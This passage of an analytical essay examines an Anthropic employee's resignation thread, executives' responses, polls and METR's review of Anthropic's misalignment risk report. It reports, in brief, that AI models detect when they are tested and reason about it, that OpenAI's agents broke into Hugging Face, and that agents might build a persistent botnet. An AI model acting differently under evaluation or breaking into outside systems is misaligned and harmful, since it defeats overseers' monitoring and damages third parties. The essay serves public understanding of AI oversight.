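Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months (*Scoop*, 2026). Critics said it was six weeks. paddo accepts four months but also cites a report that Coxon joined in July, which would make it ten weeks at most. Fortune's headline described him as alarmed by what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab," meaning Anthropic, although by any of these counts he had spent nearly all of that time at OpenAI.

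His short stay limits what he could say about Anthropic more than what he could say about the industry. In the same interview, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." So when he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, he apparently meant that joining the race was itself irresponsible. Someone who read only the thread could easily have thought he had seen Anthropic skip a safety test.

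He did report one observation from his daily work, telling Axios that AI models now detect when people are testing them and reason about it, which makes them harder to monitor. Other researchers can check this claim, and it does not depend on his opinion of his employer.

Critics of the labs often say that frightening talk about AI raises their valuations. The charge fits Coxon badly, because Anthropic employees must stay six months to keep their first shares and he left after four. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* mocked his sudden fame but accepted that he would not profit from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still owns OpenAI shares, which might gain value if alarm makes AI companies look powerful, but the ban he suggested would probably make them worth much less.

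Other critics noticed how well organized the announcement was. Eighteen minutes before Coxon's thread appeared, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive that quoted him, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. This seems to have been, as paddo says, an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees when to publish it. The planning shows that Coxon wanted attention, as would anyone who thought the world was in danger, but it has no bearing on whether Hubinger and Marks were telling the truth.

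### How far Amodei agreed

Amodei did not contradict his staff, telling CNN on September 13, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to paddo. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI. That remark came close to confirming Coxon's claim that executives soften their words for the press.

The day before the CNN interview, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers,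 and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed that every leading lab give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. He also wanted labs in democratic countries to agree, with their governments' help, on common standards and limits to the pace of progress, and he wanted those governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he thought, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

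Coxon and Amodei therefore agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." paddo calls Amodei's prescription the opposite of Coxon's and says that agreeing with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing." This goes too far, because both men wanted outsiders to have more control over the labs, and two of Amodei's three proposals depend on governments. But the only proposal he could carry out alone left Anthropic to set its own pace.

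In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to trusting Amodei with that decision. Karpf agrees that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race. The company had just had two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares. A general slowdown would benefit it by making it harder for rivals to catch up. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not require labs to give up "commercial advantage." Karpf's objection concerns who should hold the power to decide, so it would stand even if Amodei's motives were entirely sincere.

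### Reckless, candid or both

The public learned that Anthropic's staff can be candid. While the company was preparing to sell shares, Hubinger and Marks told a huge audience that its product might lead to human extinction, and their chief executive then mostly agreed. In its much blander official statement to CBS, the company cited "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry," so someone who followed only the press office would have learned far less.

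People can be honest about a risk and still be reckless in taking it. Anthropic's defense is that if it stopped, less careful companies would build the same technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 12% with Anthropic in the race and 15% without it. Taking part would then be the responsible choice, terrible as 12% is. But if Anthropic's presence makes its rivals hurry, and the chance without it would be only 9%, taking part is reckless however honest its employees are.

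Coxon and Hubinger differ mainly on this point, and neither posted evidence to settle it. Coxon told Axios that there was perhaps "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead. Marks said developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible companies. Commercial incentives are no excuse, and Marks did not say how much of the explanation they were.

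The thread also shows that staff beliefs may not guide a company's decisions. If the Anthropic employees who wanted to slow down could have made the company do so, Coxon would have had little reason to resign. Readers who took the replies as proof that Anthropic was about to stop made the same mistake as readers who take a joke about decels as proof that a lab ignores safety.

Readers can also end up punishing the more honest company. If one lab's employees discuss extinction openly and another lab's employees say nothing, the silent lab may look safer, though its staff could be just as frightened. A sensible reader would treat those posts as information about the whole industry and ask why other labs' employees had said less.

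### Why Dean Ball stopped posting analysis

In July 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he would largely stop posting analysis because readers took his words for OpenAI's. They were wrong to read his attack on open-weight models as the company's position, since OpenAI soon signed the open letter defending those models.

Ball's critics pointed to his incentives, since his employer, OpenAI, profits from closed models. Saying that he speaks only for himself does not remove that interest. It is also understandable that readers confuse his views with OpenAI's, because someone who plans for the company's future may well influence its policy. His opinions are therefore more relevant to that policy than a website engineer's.

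Ball's defenders replied that hostility drives this kind of discussion into private, where outsiders can't read or challenge it. They have a good point, since critics could examine his reasoning only because he published it. Readers can use prices and revenues to check an argument about how labs recover the cost of training, whoever makes it. If Ball makes the same argument in a private chat with officials, he still has the same financial interest, but nobody outside the chat can correct him.

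Both sides could have what they want if readers discounted Ball's conclusions because of his employer but still judged his arguments on their merits. This is hard on X, where a screenshot of one sentence can spread without the argument around it. A careful analysis also gives critics much more to attack than a three-word slogan, so if hostility drives people away, those who write analyses will probably leave before those who post jokes. Outsiders who rely on the feed would then have worse material for judging the labs.

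### How politicians and the press use the posts

Senator Bernie Sanders used the Coxon affair to argue for a bill he said he would soon introduce, which would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He wrote that the "very people building this technology admit" it could put humanity's future at risk. Senator Ted Cruz, who rarely agrees with Sanders, called the risk "scary as hell." In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg reports that all of this happened within about two days, though Sanders had been working on his bill before Coxon posted.

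Sanders's argument is sounder than most inferences from staff posts because it doesn't assume that the posts describe company policy. He argues that if employees fear the technology and their companies build it anyway, a law may be necessary. The word "admit" is persuasive because people seldom exaggerate the dangers of their own product. Skeptics answer that AI companies do exaggerate them, either to look powerful or to attract rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Axios mentions these suspicions but says that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly worried over several months of conversations. It asked officials to take the warnings seriously, though it also called them vague and "impossible to validate or appraise."

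Other readers attributed employees' statements to the company. The title of Cal Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People* presents a few researchers' fear of an accident as a threat by their employer. A threat requires an intention to cause harm, but Hubinger had described a company trying its best to prevent a disaster and not yet knowing how.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, logged the resignation and Hubinger's reply in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards, in an entry titled *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). An AI system wrote the entry's summary, and the site warns that entries do not represent the OECD's official views. A researcher who counted entries to measure how much harm AI does would include this conversation on X.

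People have used e/acc as evidence about labs in a similar way. An unnamed source told The Free Press that nearly all the employees threatening to quit OpenAI in 2023 shared the e/acc mindset. Those employees had signed a letter about who should run the company, and the source took their signatures as proof of a philosophy. Less than three years later, OpenAI's chief scientist signed a letter about slowing AI down.

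### What polls can and cannot tell

Americans had turned against the AI industry's data centers before Coxon posted. Lichtenberg reports that tracking polls by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% said building data centers rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. In both Gallup and Economist/YouGov polls, at least 71% opposed a data center in their own area.

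These questions are about construction and electricity bills. They do not measure trust in AI companies, since someone who thinks Anthropic is honest may still not want a noisy building near their home. They also do not link anyone's opinion to an employee's post.

The dates also make it unlikely that posts caused the change. Opinion turned about six months before Coxon's thread. Sharma's resignation was in February, but a million views, many of them outside the United States, could hardly have changed opinion across the country. The backlash more likely helped the thread than the other way around. To find out whether such posts affect trust, a pollster could show Coxon's thread to a random half of survey respondents and then ask everyone how much they trust the labs.

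### Risk reports, an outside review and a delay

The reports Anthropic publishes on the risks of its own models are better evidence of the company's attitude than any employee's post, because the company is responsible for every sentence in them. They also contain claims about particular models at a particular time, which outsiders can examine.

In October 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much damage. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." After seeing examples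 that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also suspected that the company monitored its models less well than the published evidence implied.

The report's finding that risk was low in July is compatible with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, because the report covers the models Anthropic had at the time, while Hubinger was thinking about superintelligence over the next ten years. METR's reasoning links the two. If the risk is low mostly because the models' capabilities are weak, it will rise as they improve unless the safeguards improve too. Someone who read only X might believe that today's Claude is about to kill people. The report alone might leave a reader unaware of how worried the head of alignment science is about Claude's successors.

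METR looked for weaknesses and found some, so its review also gives outsiders information that Coxon's thread could not. Coxon had been at Anthropic for a few months, worked on pretraining and had seen no compromise on safety. Anthropic was fairly open in letting METR publish its findings, although it also decided what to leave out of the public version.

Decisions that cost money are better evidence still. On November 30, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. A lab that delays its next model gives competitors time to catch up, which is a bigger sacrifice than the minute an employee spends posting a warning.

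Coxon's thread may have contributed to the delay, which came less than three months later, but Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted it. He had written in September that he became convinced of the need for pacing over the previous few months, a period that includes the July letter, the Hugging Face break-in and the thread. His employees may have persuaded him, or he may have reached the same view from the same evidence.

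The delay may also matter less than it seems. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so a lot of its progress does not have to wait for January. The six-week delay is a real sacrifice for a company in a race, and it is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders take the danger seriously, though weak evidence that they have reduced it much.
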